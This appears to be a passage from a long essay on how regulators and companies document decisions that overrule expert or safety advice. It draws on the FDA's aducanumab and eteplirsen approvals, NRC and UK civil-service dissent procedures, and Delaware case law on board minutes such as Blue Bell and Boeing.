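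On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on that basis, using accelerated approval. Under this route, a drug for a serious disease can reach the market if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results.

Three members of the committee resigned within days: Joel Perlmutter; David Knopman, who had not taken part in the November meeting; and Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history. Kesselheim also co-wrote two of the main studies of how the FDA treats its committees, so those studies share an author who was involved in this dispute.

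Later that month the FDA released internal memoranda by Dunn and more senior officials. Dunn still thought EMERGE persuasive but conceded that the conflicting trials left some uncertainty about the benefit. He argued that accelerated approval was a suitable way to deal with that uncertainty. According to the memoranda, aducanumab had reduced plaque in both trials, and more so at higher doses, and across several antibodies greater plaque reduction tended to accompany slower decline. Daval and Kesselheim report that the agency also published a short, separate response to some of the topics the committee had raised.

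### Judging the FDA's reasons

The Clean Air Act does not bind the FDA, but the courts' tests are a fair way to judge these memoranda, which do well on several points. Senior officials signed them and acknowledged in them that the committee disagreed. The memoranda were technical enough to meet the *Pfizer* standard, and they were written at the time of the decision, so nobody could dismiss them as a justification lawyers added later.

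The FDA's written reasons are weaker on the central scientific dispute. The committee had said that EMERGE was not sufficient evidence for the drug, and the FDA largely sidestepped this by changing what had to be shown about the drug. Approval then depended on the link between plaque and symptoms. ENGAGE was the most obvious evidence against that link, because the drug had cleared plaque in that trial without helping patients. The FDA replied that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose. This was plausible, but it rested on analyses chosen after the results were known, the kind the committee had distrusted. The agency also needed a good explanation for abandoning what Dunn had told the committee about surrogates. Concern about leftover uncertainty explains why the FDA wanted another route to approval, but not why amyloid had become a reliable enough guide in seven months.

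*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staff of two committees of the US House of Representatives, found that the FDA had considered the drug for traditional approval for nine months and then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review. It also found that the agency and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year to July 2020, and that the FDA had not properly documented all its contacts. The health department's inspector general later raised concerns about the approval. This evidence suggests that officials decided on approval before they settled on the grounds for it, though it doesn't prove that the stated reasons were insincere.

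The FDA's defence is still stronger than the outcry suggested. Congress created accelerated approval for cases where the benefit is uncertain and patients have few alternatives, and using it means accepting that some of the drugs will disappoint. Five committee members had found strong evidence of a biological effect and none had denied it. The amyloid theory also gained support when two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, cleared plaque and modestly slowed decline in large trials. The FDA gave both traditional approval. Critics who had called amyloid a dead end were at least partly wrong.

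The confirmatory trial would have given the best evidence of whether the FDA or its committee was right about aducanumab, but it was never completed. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and few people ever took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, and said that safety and efficacy were not the reason.

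The easiest failure to avoid was procedural. Once the FDA saw that its decision would depend on amyloid as a surrogate, it could have called the committee back and asked whether members accepted that surrogate. They might well have said no, but the FDA's memoranda would then have responded to advice on the question its decision depended on, and the public could have compared the committee's view with the agency's.

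### A promise to explain approvals

As part of a transparency initiative launched in June 2009, the FDA had already pledged to explain why it had not followed an advisory panel's recommendations. The pledge appeared to cover only drugs it approved against advice, not those it refused, according to SRA's *US FDA to explain why some approval decisions differ*, a trade press report.

Even on that narrow reading, the FDA has only partly kept its promise. It published long explanations for approving aducanumab and eteplirsen, which had divided its staff. For other approvals, Daval and Kesselheim found only that the agency sometimes acknowledges the committee's recommendation in the documents it releases with a new drug. When it refused a product, it gave no public response to the committee.

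Part of the reason was confidentiality. The FDA long treated a refusal as a private matter between itself and the company, but in 2025 it began publishing its refusal letters. These usefully explain what is wrong with a company's application, but they are not written as a reply to the committee and need not mention its vote.

A duty to explain only approvals also favours rejection, because an official must publicly defend approving a drug against advice but can reject one the committee supported without giving reasons. Patients who might have benefited from a rejected drug deserve an explanation as much as patients who might be harmed by an approved one. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem by requiring the EPA to explain any important difference between its limit and what its advisers wanted, whether the limit is stricter or looser.

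### Whether having to give reasons improves decisions

Whether people decide better when they have to explain themselves depends heavily on when they learn that they must and who their audience will be. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under rather specific conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. Their audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reach the decision than with how it turns out. They should not know what the audience wants to hear, and they should regard its questions as legitimate.

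In an experiment that Tetlock reported in 1983, the effect of having to justify a verdict depended on when participants learned about it. They read the evidence from a murder case, in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They usually gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict did not make this mistake, but those who found out only afterwards did. In later work, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that people who had already committed themselves to a view responded to accountability mainly by thinking up more arguments for that view.

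Accountability can even make judgement worse. In another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details, presumably because they wanted to seem thorough. Most of this research involved students in laboratory sessions of about an hour, and an agency head with a legal staff is in a very different position. Still, the findings suggest that a rationale written after the decision will mostly be a defence of it. The decision-maker should write a draft while the choice is still open, and should know from the start that someone competent will read it.

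Company law offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Companies listed in Britain must either follow each provision of a code of good governance or explain why they have not ("comply or explain"). Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and classified their explanations. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that did not comply often gave shareholders standard phrases with no information about their circumstances. In 2011 the European Commission cited a study of companies across the EU which found that more than 60% of departures from national codes lacked a sufficient explanation.

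The comparison is loose because these companies were departing from a general code, not from expert advice on a particular danger. Still, the evidence shows that a bare duty to explain achieves little. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies which departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own performed better than the rest, including those that complied fully. This does not show that explaining helps, since good managers may write better explanations. But it suggests that a specific explanation is informative, and that investors would be unwise to treat every departure as a fault.

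The EPA gives fuller reasons than most of these companies, at least partly because judges can send its rules back. Shareholders could punish an empty explanation, but few read it closely and fewer would sell their shares over it. An organisation that wants real reasons therefore needs a reader who can send back a bad explanation before the decision takes effect.

### What the rationale should contain

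The cases above suggest seven things to write down for each recommendation that the decision-maker rejects, in whole or in part.

| Element | What to write | The case for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | The recommendation's number, and how much of it the decision rejects | The EPA claimed that its limit on fine particles was consistent with advice it had rejected |
| Disputed claim | The exact statement in dispute, and what the decision-maker accepts | With ozone, nobody could tell whether the two sides disagreed about science |
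| Evidence | The data behind the decision, including the strongest evidence against it | Aducanumab cleared plaque in ENGAGE without helping patients |
| Ground | Evidence, tolerance of risk, or a matter outside the advisers' remit | Each calls for a different kind of reply |
| Remaining risk | How large it is, and who bears it | "Benefits outweigh risks" commits nobody to a figure |
| Reversal | What observation would change the decision, and when someone will check | The FDA allowed almost nine years for a confirmatory trial, which Biogen abandoned |
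| Name and date | Who decided, and when they wrote the reasons | Judges disregarded an argument that the EPA's lawyers added later |

In an invented case, a company plans to sell hospitals a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. In a bench test, 2 of 400 pumps lost battery power without sounding an alarm. The company's safety panel advises delaying the launch until the supplier fixes the battery, because ward staff might not notice a stopped pump. The company decides to launch anyway, and its first draft of the reasons reads as follows.

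> We have carefully considered the panel's concerns and take patient safety seriously. We are confident that the benefits of launching on schedule outweigh the remaining risks.

This draft is quicker to write than a better one would be, but the panel could not reply to it because it makes no claim that anyone could test. The same wording would fit a faulty plug or a poisonous coating equally well.

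> Recommendation 4, of 3 March, was to delay all sales until the supplier has fixed the battery. We accept it for pumps used at home and reject it for hospital wards.
>
> We accept that 2 of 400 pumps stopped silently, and that the true rate could be as high as 1.8%. We dispute the claim that ward staff would not notice in time. In a trial that ended on 10 March, after the panel had reported, nurses noticed all 60 staged stoppages within four minutes. The nurses knew that a trial was under way, so they may have been more alert than usual.
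>
> Our main ground is therefore this new evidence. We are also accepting a risk that the panel would not. If we supply 1,000 pumps, we expect about 5 silent stoppages and possibly 18. Sixty successes cannot rule out that staff would miss one stoppage in 20, so in a bad case about one patient would go without medicine for more than four minutes. Hospitals must not use the pump for drugs where such a gap would be dangerous.
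>
> We will halt sales if staff miss any stoppage for more than ten minutes, or if more than 10 of the first 1,000 pumps stop silently. The head of safety will report both counts on 1 September.
>
> Chief executive, 14 March

The second version may still be wrong. The panel could object that 60 staged stoppages on wards where nurses expected them prove very little, or that night staff look after more patients. It could also ask why the company did not wait for the new battery, since the rationale doesn't explain this. The second version makes these objections easy to raise, and the company would have to answer them.

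## Recording dissent inside the organisation

The person who writes the reasons for a decision has usually won the argument. Outside advisers who are overruled can resign or speak to the press, but employees normally have to go on working for whoever overruled them, and their analysis may survive only in drafts and emails. A signed dissent record keeps that analysis with the decision. Company directors can have their dissent minuted, but employees need another procedure, and public bodies have created several.

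### The FDA's action package

When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes an "action package" of the documents behind the decision. Section 505(l)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (title 21, U.S. Code, 2020) requires the package to include a summary review that notes disagreements and explains how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary writes a separate document. Once a scientific review is final, management may not alter it.

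Managers can still overrule a reviewer under this law, but they cannot make it look as though the reviewer agreed. The protection begins only when the review is final, so it does not protect reviewers from pressure while they are still writing.

Each discipline at the FDA, such as statistics or pharmacology, used to write its own review, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that sued the agency over the reviews. In June 2019 the FDA announced that it had begun using an integrated review process. A joint document can still note that the statistician disagreed, but readers may no longer get the argument in the statistician's own words.

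### The eteplirsen dispute

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells against the strain of contraction. They lose physical function in childhood and adolescence and die young. The company Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen to make muscle cells produce a shortened form of the protein in about 13% of patients. Its main study had 12 boys. A 2013 paper on that study reported a remarkable rise in dystrophin, which greatly excited families. The results looked much weaker when three pathologists re-read the images without knowing which samples came from treated boys.

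*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) gives the fullest account of what followed. Luciana Borio was the FDA's acting chief scientist and chaired the board that heard the internal appeal. On 25 April 2016, the advisory committee voted narrowly against accelerated approval, which Borio counts as 7 to 6 instead of 8 to 5. The committee also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to the mistake of rejecting one that works, which mostly hurts patients.

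The FDA's review team unanimously opposed approving eteplirsen. On 4 May Woodcock told its members that she intended to approve the drug anyway, before she had seen even drafts of their final reviews. They urged her to wait for muscle samples from another trial, and she did. On 3 June she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving the data if they showed a meaningful increase in dystrophin. The data, from 12 patients, were disappointing. Dystrophin had risen by an average of about 0.3% of the normal level. Woodcock kept to her decision and signed a statement of her reasons on 14 July.

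By then the two sides disagreed only about whether the drug increased dystrophin enough to be reasonably likely to help patients. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, accepted that dystrophin was the right protein to measure and that the drug had increased it, but he thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level. He compared the drug's effect to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a pavement under ten inches of snow. Woodcock answered that laboratories had measured dystrophin too inconsistently to support a threshold, and that even a small delay in a boy's decline would be worth having. She also argued that a fatal childhood disease with no approved therapy justified as much flexibility as the law allowed.

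Unger appealed on 18 July and asked for a review of the science, but the board could examine only the process, including whether the drug centre had considered the evidence and given him a hearing. Ordinarily, a panel inside the centre would have reviewed the science earlier, typically with one member chosen from a list supplied by the dissenter. But the rules were not written for a dispute with the centre's own director. The panel would have advised Woodcock, the director, who had already decided, so both sides agreed that convening it would be futile.

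On 8 August Borio reported that Unger had had an adequate opportunity to present his views, as he conceded. But the board was troubled by Woodcock's early involvement, which it feared had discouraged debate. When she circulated her draft reasons, most of the team did not try to challenge her conclusion. One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously, knew the relevant literature well and saw new arguments in the draft, but said nothing because the decision seemed settled. Woodcock also wrote in her final version that she had read Unger's review, although he did not finish it until two days later and she had apparently seen a draft.

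In the interviews, Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it could not afford to go on studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. It may be sensible for a regulator to worry about a company's finances, but they are not evidence that its drug works.

The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene a panel of experts. Borio added that, in her opinion, the data did not support approval. Califf ruled on 16 September and deferred to Woodcock. According to the Lincoln Daily News, he found no basis for thinking that patients or other outside pressures had unduly influenced her, but warned against treating such a flawed development programme as a broad precedent. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he thought the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion and that he had no technical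 expertise to add. He later said that a political appointee should not be "delving into individual product decisions", as quoted in BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016).

For that reason, a commissioner could reasonably decline to decide the science personally, but it did not justify failing to convene the experts, who would have decided it for him. Unger's scientific objection went through a formal appeal without any independent panel ruling on it.

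The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and made the dispute public, publishing Unger's 27-page appeal and the memoranda by Borio, Woodcock and Califf. In a footnote, Califf suggested a dialogue leading to correction or retraction of the 2013 paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. The paper's corresponding author called the allegations unfounded. The FDA later released more documents, including an email in which Unger warned that the agency might now approve drugs for rare diseases solely on the centre director's opinion, as CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* recounts.

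The FDA revised its procedure for scientific disputes in 2021. But the Federation of American Scientists' *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm* points out that each centre may still choose whether to adopt the recommended practices. The federation wants the practices to be compulsory, and wants impartial parties, possibly from outside government, to advise on difficult cases.

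### What later trials showed

Because Unger put his predictions in writing, people can check them. He wrote that eteplirsen would very probably stay on the market indefinitely, whether or not anyone verified that it worked. Nearly ten years later, in June 2026, Sarepta still described it as under accelerated approval.

The FDA had required only a study of whether higher doses of eteplirsen work better, not of whether the drug slows the disease, according to BioPharma Dive (2025). The EU Clinical Trials Register lists a 96-week trial in which 79 patients received eteplirsen, but the investigators did not assign treatment at random and everyone knew who was getting the drug. Such a trial is weak evidence of whether the drug helps patients walk or climb, because their performance depends partly on effort and hope.

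The nearest thing to a proper test was a confirmatory trial of two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which work in the same way on other mutations. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main goal. After 96 weeks, treated patients did not climb four steps significantly faster than those on placebo. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025), a patient group, reports the company's view that the trends favoured treatment and that the drugs did better once it excluded participants whose time in the trial overlapped with the pandemic. The FDA agreed in 2026 to consider both drugs for full approval. The results give little support to Woodcock's expectation that tiny increases in dystrophin would benefit patients, though they do not prove that eteplirsen fails.

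Unger was also largely right about precedent. Golodirsen's application relied on the same unvalidated marker, and the drug raised worries about infections and kidney damage. Unger objected again. The FDA rejected the drug, then reversed its decision when Sarepta appealed. Peter Stein, the official who granted the appeal, also pointed out that the company had not carried out eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time, according to Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

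### Making the minister sign

The British civil service uses a much shorter document, the ministerial direction. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary, who is its most senior official. The accounting officer answers for how the department spends public money, checks major proposals against Treasury standards and takes any problem to the minister. If the minister wants to go ahead regardless, the officer should ask for a direction, which is a formal written instruction. Since 2011 the government has presumed that directions will be public unless the matter must stay confidential, according to its *Ministerial Directions* collection.

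The Institute for Government (2021) explains that an official can seek a ministerial direction on grounds of value for money, feasibility, regularity or propriety, and that once the minister signs it, the minister is accountable for the spending instead of the official. Prospect's *No, minister* describes the direction as protection for civil servants. The direction also usefully requires the minister to overrule the official in writing rather than informally in a meeting.

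Directions are rare. The government published none between 2011 and 2014, and 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. According to an undated Treasury answer on the website Parallel Parliament, 41 had been published since April 2011, and permanent secretaries or their acting equivalents had requested 38 of them. A more junior engineer or economist who sees a problem must first persuade the accounting officer to object. The grounds for objecting also concern public money, so a dangerous but affordable policy might not qualify.

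Even when a direction is confidential, the officer sends it and the request for it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, explains why secrecy is necessary, and says when the secrecy should end, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. The public cannot tell how often this happens. When a member asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish that information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

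### Two procedures at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's civilian reactors, lets employees dissent formally both before and after it adopts a position. Before it issues an important document, the relevant staff and managers sign to show that they concur. An employee who helped create or review the document can file a "non-concurrence" instead, according to NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*. If the agency has already adopted the position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC directive on these opinions covers established technical, legal and policy positions, and preserves the employee's right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or to Congress.

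Staff filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and managers decided 24 of them, according to the NRC (2014). The figures don't show how often the dissenter changed anything. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use this process. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* concluded that the non-concurrence process was valuable and generally worked as intended, though with room for improvement.

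A study by Renee Pedersen, who had run both programmes for many years, was less reassuring. The NRC circulated her 100-page report on reprisal and chilling effects among its staff in January 2018, the month she retired. According to Utility Dive, it included surveys from 2013 and 2016 of employees who had filed differing opinions. They were better placed to know the consequences of filing than respondents to the general survey, most of whom had never filed. Lochbaum (2018) drew on the report in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Dave Lochbaum, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, was a long-standing critic of the NRC, but he based this conclusion on the agency's own study.

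The NRC began a project to improve both procedures that March, and Harrison (2018) wrote it up in November in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*. Speed was still a problem seven years later, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) urged faster decisions on differing opinions, ways to settle them without escalation, and effort proportionate to the safety issue at stake. Proportionate effort is sensible if someone other than the manager under challenge judges how serious the issue is.

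### How the designs compare

| | FDA action package | Ministerial direction | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the record | Nobody needs to, because reviewers write reviews as part of their job | The accounting officer | An employee who helped to write or review the document | An employee who disputes an established position |
| Who signs | Each reviewer, and a director who disagrees | The minister | The employee and the managers who respond | The employee and the manager who decides the case |
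| Whether the decision waits | No general pause for dissent, though eteplirsen's approval waited two months for the appeal | Yes, until the minister gives the instruction | The objection arrives before the agency issues the document | No, the agency has already adopted the position |
| Who sees the dissent | The public, after an approval | Normally the public, otherwise two committee chairs | Managers, and the public if the employee asks and the NRC clears the file | Managers, and the public on the same terms |

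The FDA's design preserves the most detail, and the British one most clearly identifies who is responsible. An organisation could easily use both by keeping every reviewer's signed analysis and requiring the person who overrules it to sign an instruction to proceed. The two documents don't ensure that the dissenter gets a fair hearing on the substance, which requires that someone who does not report to the decision-maker can examine the technical question while the decision is still open.

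Organisations also need a rule that the decision-maker signs only after reading the final dissent. Woodcock finished her reasons before Unger finished his, and he later produced charts she had never seen. He doubted they would have changed her mind, but under this rule the decision-maker would at least have read everything in the dissent.

### The cost of dissenting

One objection to all these procedures is that hardly anyone uses them, because formal dissent damages careers. Their use is certainly low. Around 2013 the Institute for Government noted that no permanent secretary had obtained a direction since 2010, although the government's own reviewers had given 31 of 191 major projects one of their two worst ratings. Those ratings indicated delivery problems, which don't always justify a formal objection, but at least some of the permanent secretaries probably had misgivings.

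Low numbers may also mean that the possibility of a direction is enough to change ministers' decisions. According to the Institute for Government, ministers who hear that a policy is poor value will normally choose another option. A count of formal dissents cannot show whether this or fear explains the low numbers, and organisations do not always keep records that could. When an MP asked in 1999 how often permanent secretaries had filed notes of dissent, the prime minister replied that the government kept no central record unless the note had led to a direction (Hansard, 1999).

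The eteplirsen case strengthens the objection. By the time of Borio's report, at least two members of the review team had left the FDA or were leaving, after pressure from inside and outside the agency. Unger, a senior director, was heard, but Borio attributed this to his perseverance, his confidence in his own expertise and "perhaps dint of personality". If a procedure requires those qualities, most staff who disagree will go unheard.

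Only Unger appealed, but the other reviewers' opposition was also on file because their job included writing down their conclusions. Other organisations can copy this by asking everyone who worked on a decision to sign a short statement that they agree, disagree, or lack the information to judge. People can then disagree without finding a special form or meeting an ombudsman. Some will still tick "agree" to avoid trouble, and more may do so if they expect their answers to be published, but the organisation will no longer be treating silence as agreement.

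Managers should also keep their conclusions to themselves until this routine is complete and the reviews are final. Woodcock's reviewers stopped arguing once they knew what she had decided, and no form would have changed that. A manager should not write the next appraisal of an employee who has opposed them, and someone outside the management chain should compare dissenters' later ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues. With only two or three cases a year, as at the NRC, a statistical pattern would take many years to detect, so the same person should also interview each dissenter a year or two later.

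## What board minutes should show

When a company's board overrules safety advice, the minutes of the meeting are the official record of its decision. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, the *General Corporation Law* requires one officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings but lets the company decide how much detail to include.

That officer is usually the company secretary, who is often a lawyer. The secretary drafts the minutes from notes, executives and outside lawyers may edit them, and the directors approve them at their next meeting, perhaps two or three months later. If the product has hurt someone in the meantime, everyone who edits the draft will know. A board that has rejected safety advice should therefore settle the wording within days.

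Delaware also lets a board act without meeting, normally only if every director consents in writing. A director who objects to an override can refuse to sign, which forces the board to meet and keep minutes.

Minutes should record the expert advice and the board's reasons for rejecting it, but there are good reasons to leave out who said what. A plaintiff can quote a stray remark out of context, and directors may speak less freely if they expect to read their words in a lawsuit. A long account also makes any omission look deliberate. Lawyers therefore often advise keeping minutes to a short record of who attended, what they discussed, which documents they had and how they voted. Richard Renck of the law firm Duane Morris, in *Another "Minute About Minutes"* (2026), advises boards to match the detail to the importance of the subject, so that a merger gets more space than a minor matter such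 as cafeteria supplies.

### Following advice and rejecting it

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers reliance on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. Uebler, in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argues that even directors with a personal interest in a decision should have this defence.

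Directors who reject advice have no matching protection. They must rely instead on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. This presumption is strong, and judges rarely second-guess a lawful risk. But a plaintiff can attack it by showing that the directors did not inform themselves, and the minutes are the natural place to show that they did. If the board prefers a second expert who is less worried, the minutes should state why the company chose that expert and whether the second expert saw the first one's evidence. Otherwise the company will appear to have shopped for a convenient opinion.

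Many other states base their law on the American Bar Association's Model Business Corporation Act. Its section 8.24(d) treats directors who attend a meeting as agreeing to whatever the board does there, unless they object at the start to holding the meeting, have their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or give written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. Arguing against a proposal and then staying silent during the vote does not count as dissent. A director who votes in favour loses the right to dissent.

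Delaware has no general rule of this kind, although directors there can escape liability for unlawful dividends by promptly recording their dissent. A recorded vote can still affect how judges see a director. The board of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, once voted to split the jobs of chairman and chief executive, then reversed itself when Paul Kruse, who held both, threatened to resign as chief executive. Only W.J. Rankin and one other director voted against the reversal. A trial judge later took Rankin's vote as evidence that he could decide impartially whether the company should sue Kruse. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because Rankin owed his long career to the Kruse family and suing someone is a much bigger step than voting against them.

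### Blue Bell's minutes

Rankin's independence mattered because a shareholder wanted to sue Blue Bell's executives and directors on the company's behalf. In 2015 the company had recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors act in bad faith if they make no real effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to their attention, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

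The shareholder had obtained the board's minutes and could compare them with what managers knew.

| Meeting | What managers knew | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2014 | Samples from the Oklahoma plant had tested positive for listeria twice that month | Nothing about listeria |
| 29 April 2014 | Listeria tests were positive again, and counts of other bacteria were far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and "a good report" from the Texas environmental regulator |
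| 30 September 2014 | Positive listeria tests had continued, with ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall had begun two days earlier | The FDA was working with Texas inspectors on the recall |

Two courts drew opposite conclusions from these minutes. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, noted that managers had regularly reported to the board on operations and concluded that a monitoring system existed, even if it had failed. The Supreme Court said that managers discuss operations at almost any board meeting, so treating that as enough would make the duty meaningless. Blue Bell had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must pass on safety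 reports. Managers had given the board some good news about safety but none of the bad news. The court inferred that the directors had made no effort to set up a reporting system, and it let the case proceed.

At that early stage, judges must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour, so the ruling did not establish what the directors knew. This was also not an override, because nobody had given them a warning to reject. But the minutes show a drafting fault that would matter in an override. The entry repeated one manager's summary that an audit "went well" and gave no findings that a director could question.

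### Boeing's minutes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders obtained a great many company records and sued. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss their claim against the directors (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021).

According to the allegations, no Boeing board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. JD Supra notes the allegation that directors focused on rapid production instead. Boeing had handed over so many documents that the court thought it fair to infer that, if they showed no safety discussion, none had taken place.

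The court also treated the first crash as a warning that the directors had ignored. In February 2019 the board considered the aircraft's airworthiness and decided to postpone any investigation of its own until regulators finished theirs. This recorded decision counted against the directors. So did public statements by the lead director, David Calhoun, that the board had responded quickly to the crashes. The records contradicted these statements, and the judge inferred that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

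The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders.

### What shareholders can see since 2025

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need only a "credible basis" for suspicion, the lowest burden of proof in Delaware. In March 2025 the state narrowed what they can obtain. "Books and records" now means a fixed list of formal documents, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie says these include board and committee minutes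 and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions. Managers' emails are not on the list, and they were already hard to obtain, as the law firm Morris James points out in its summary of *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk*, a December 2025 decision under the old law.

A court can still look beyond the list in two situations. If the company lacks certain formal records, including board minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent (Goodwin, 2025). The other situation is where shareholders show a compelling need for specific records and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that those records are essential to their purpose.

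The August 2026 ruling in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026) suggests that the second test is demanding. Dayforce, a payroll software company, had agreed to sell itself to the investment firm Thoma Bravo for about $12.3 billion. It told shareholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before the deal was signed. The day after the announcement, its chief executive posted "This will continue to be fun!!" Some of the board's private sessions had no separate minutes, and the shareholders pointed to differences between the company's public account of the negotiations and the minutes that existed.

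The magistrate found that all this justified an investigation, but refused to order production of the informal messages about the chief executive's future role because the shareholders had not proved that the messages were essential. Renck notes that older precedents might have allowed shareholders to inspect such messages.

Other recent rulings give less guidance. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) describes a case in which the company did not appear to defend itself. Rosenello and Brown, in *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence*, report that in March 2026 Delaware's highest court let judges consider evidence that emerges after a shareholder's request, but only in exceptional circumstances.

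Formal minutes now matter more to both shareholders and directors. Shareholders who find a gap in the minutes often cannot fill it unless their lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, after which they can demand emails through ordinary discovery. Good minutes help directors because, as Goodwin notes, the company can insist that any complaint incorporate everything it handed over. The judge can then read the full minutes, even if the shareholder has quoted only one damaging line.

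The new law also creates a bad incentive to keep safety warnings from the board, because a written warning that reaches the board before a vote is open to inspection, while one that goes no further than a manager usually is not. A company that takes safety advice seriously should give its advisers the right to put their recommendations in the board's papers, in their own words.

### Resigning over a disagreement

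A dissent in the minutes normally stays inside the company, but if a director resigns over a disagreement, the company may have to disclose it. US companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission use Form 8-K to announce major events, usually within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors who resign, or refuse to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. If an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it and file any letter the director wrote about it. The director can also reply to the company's description, and the company must file the reply.

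In 2006 Tom Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in protest at how its chair had handled an investigation into leaks. The company read its disclosure duty narrowly and reported the resignation but not the reason, because it had concluded that Perkins disagreed with the chair and not with the company. The SEC found in 2007 that it should have disclosed the disagreement.

The rule does not apply to most private companies, and it is easy to avoid if a director cites only personal reasons for leaving. A director who leaves over rejected safety advice should therefore put the reason in a letter, which a reporting company will have to file.

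### Whether a record increases liability

Some directors fear, with reason, that a minute recording an override will become the best evidence against them. A shareholder who claims that directors ignored a warning must show that they knew about it, and the minute shows that they did. People injured by the product can use the same minute to argue that the company knowingly endangered them, which in many states can lead to punitive damages.

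Leaving the warning out of the minutes is not much safer. Blue Bell's directors faced a lawsuit largely because of what was missing from their minutes. Written advice probably survives in the adviser's files and the board's papers, so if the minutes omit it, there would be proof that the directors received a warning but none that they considered it.

Several cases cited in *Marchand* suggest that directors do better in court when the record contains both the problem and a response. In 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Duke Energy's directors over pollution from coal ash ponds, though Leo Strine, who later wrote *Marchand*, dissented. Presentations to the board had described both the problems and what managers were doing about them. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors, even though defects had killed customers,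 because the company had a system for reporting risks to the board.

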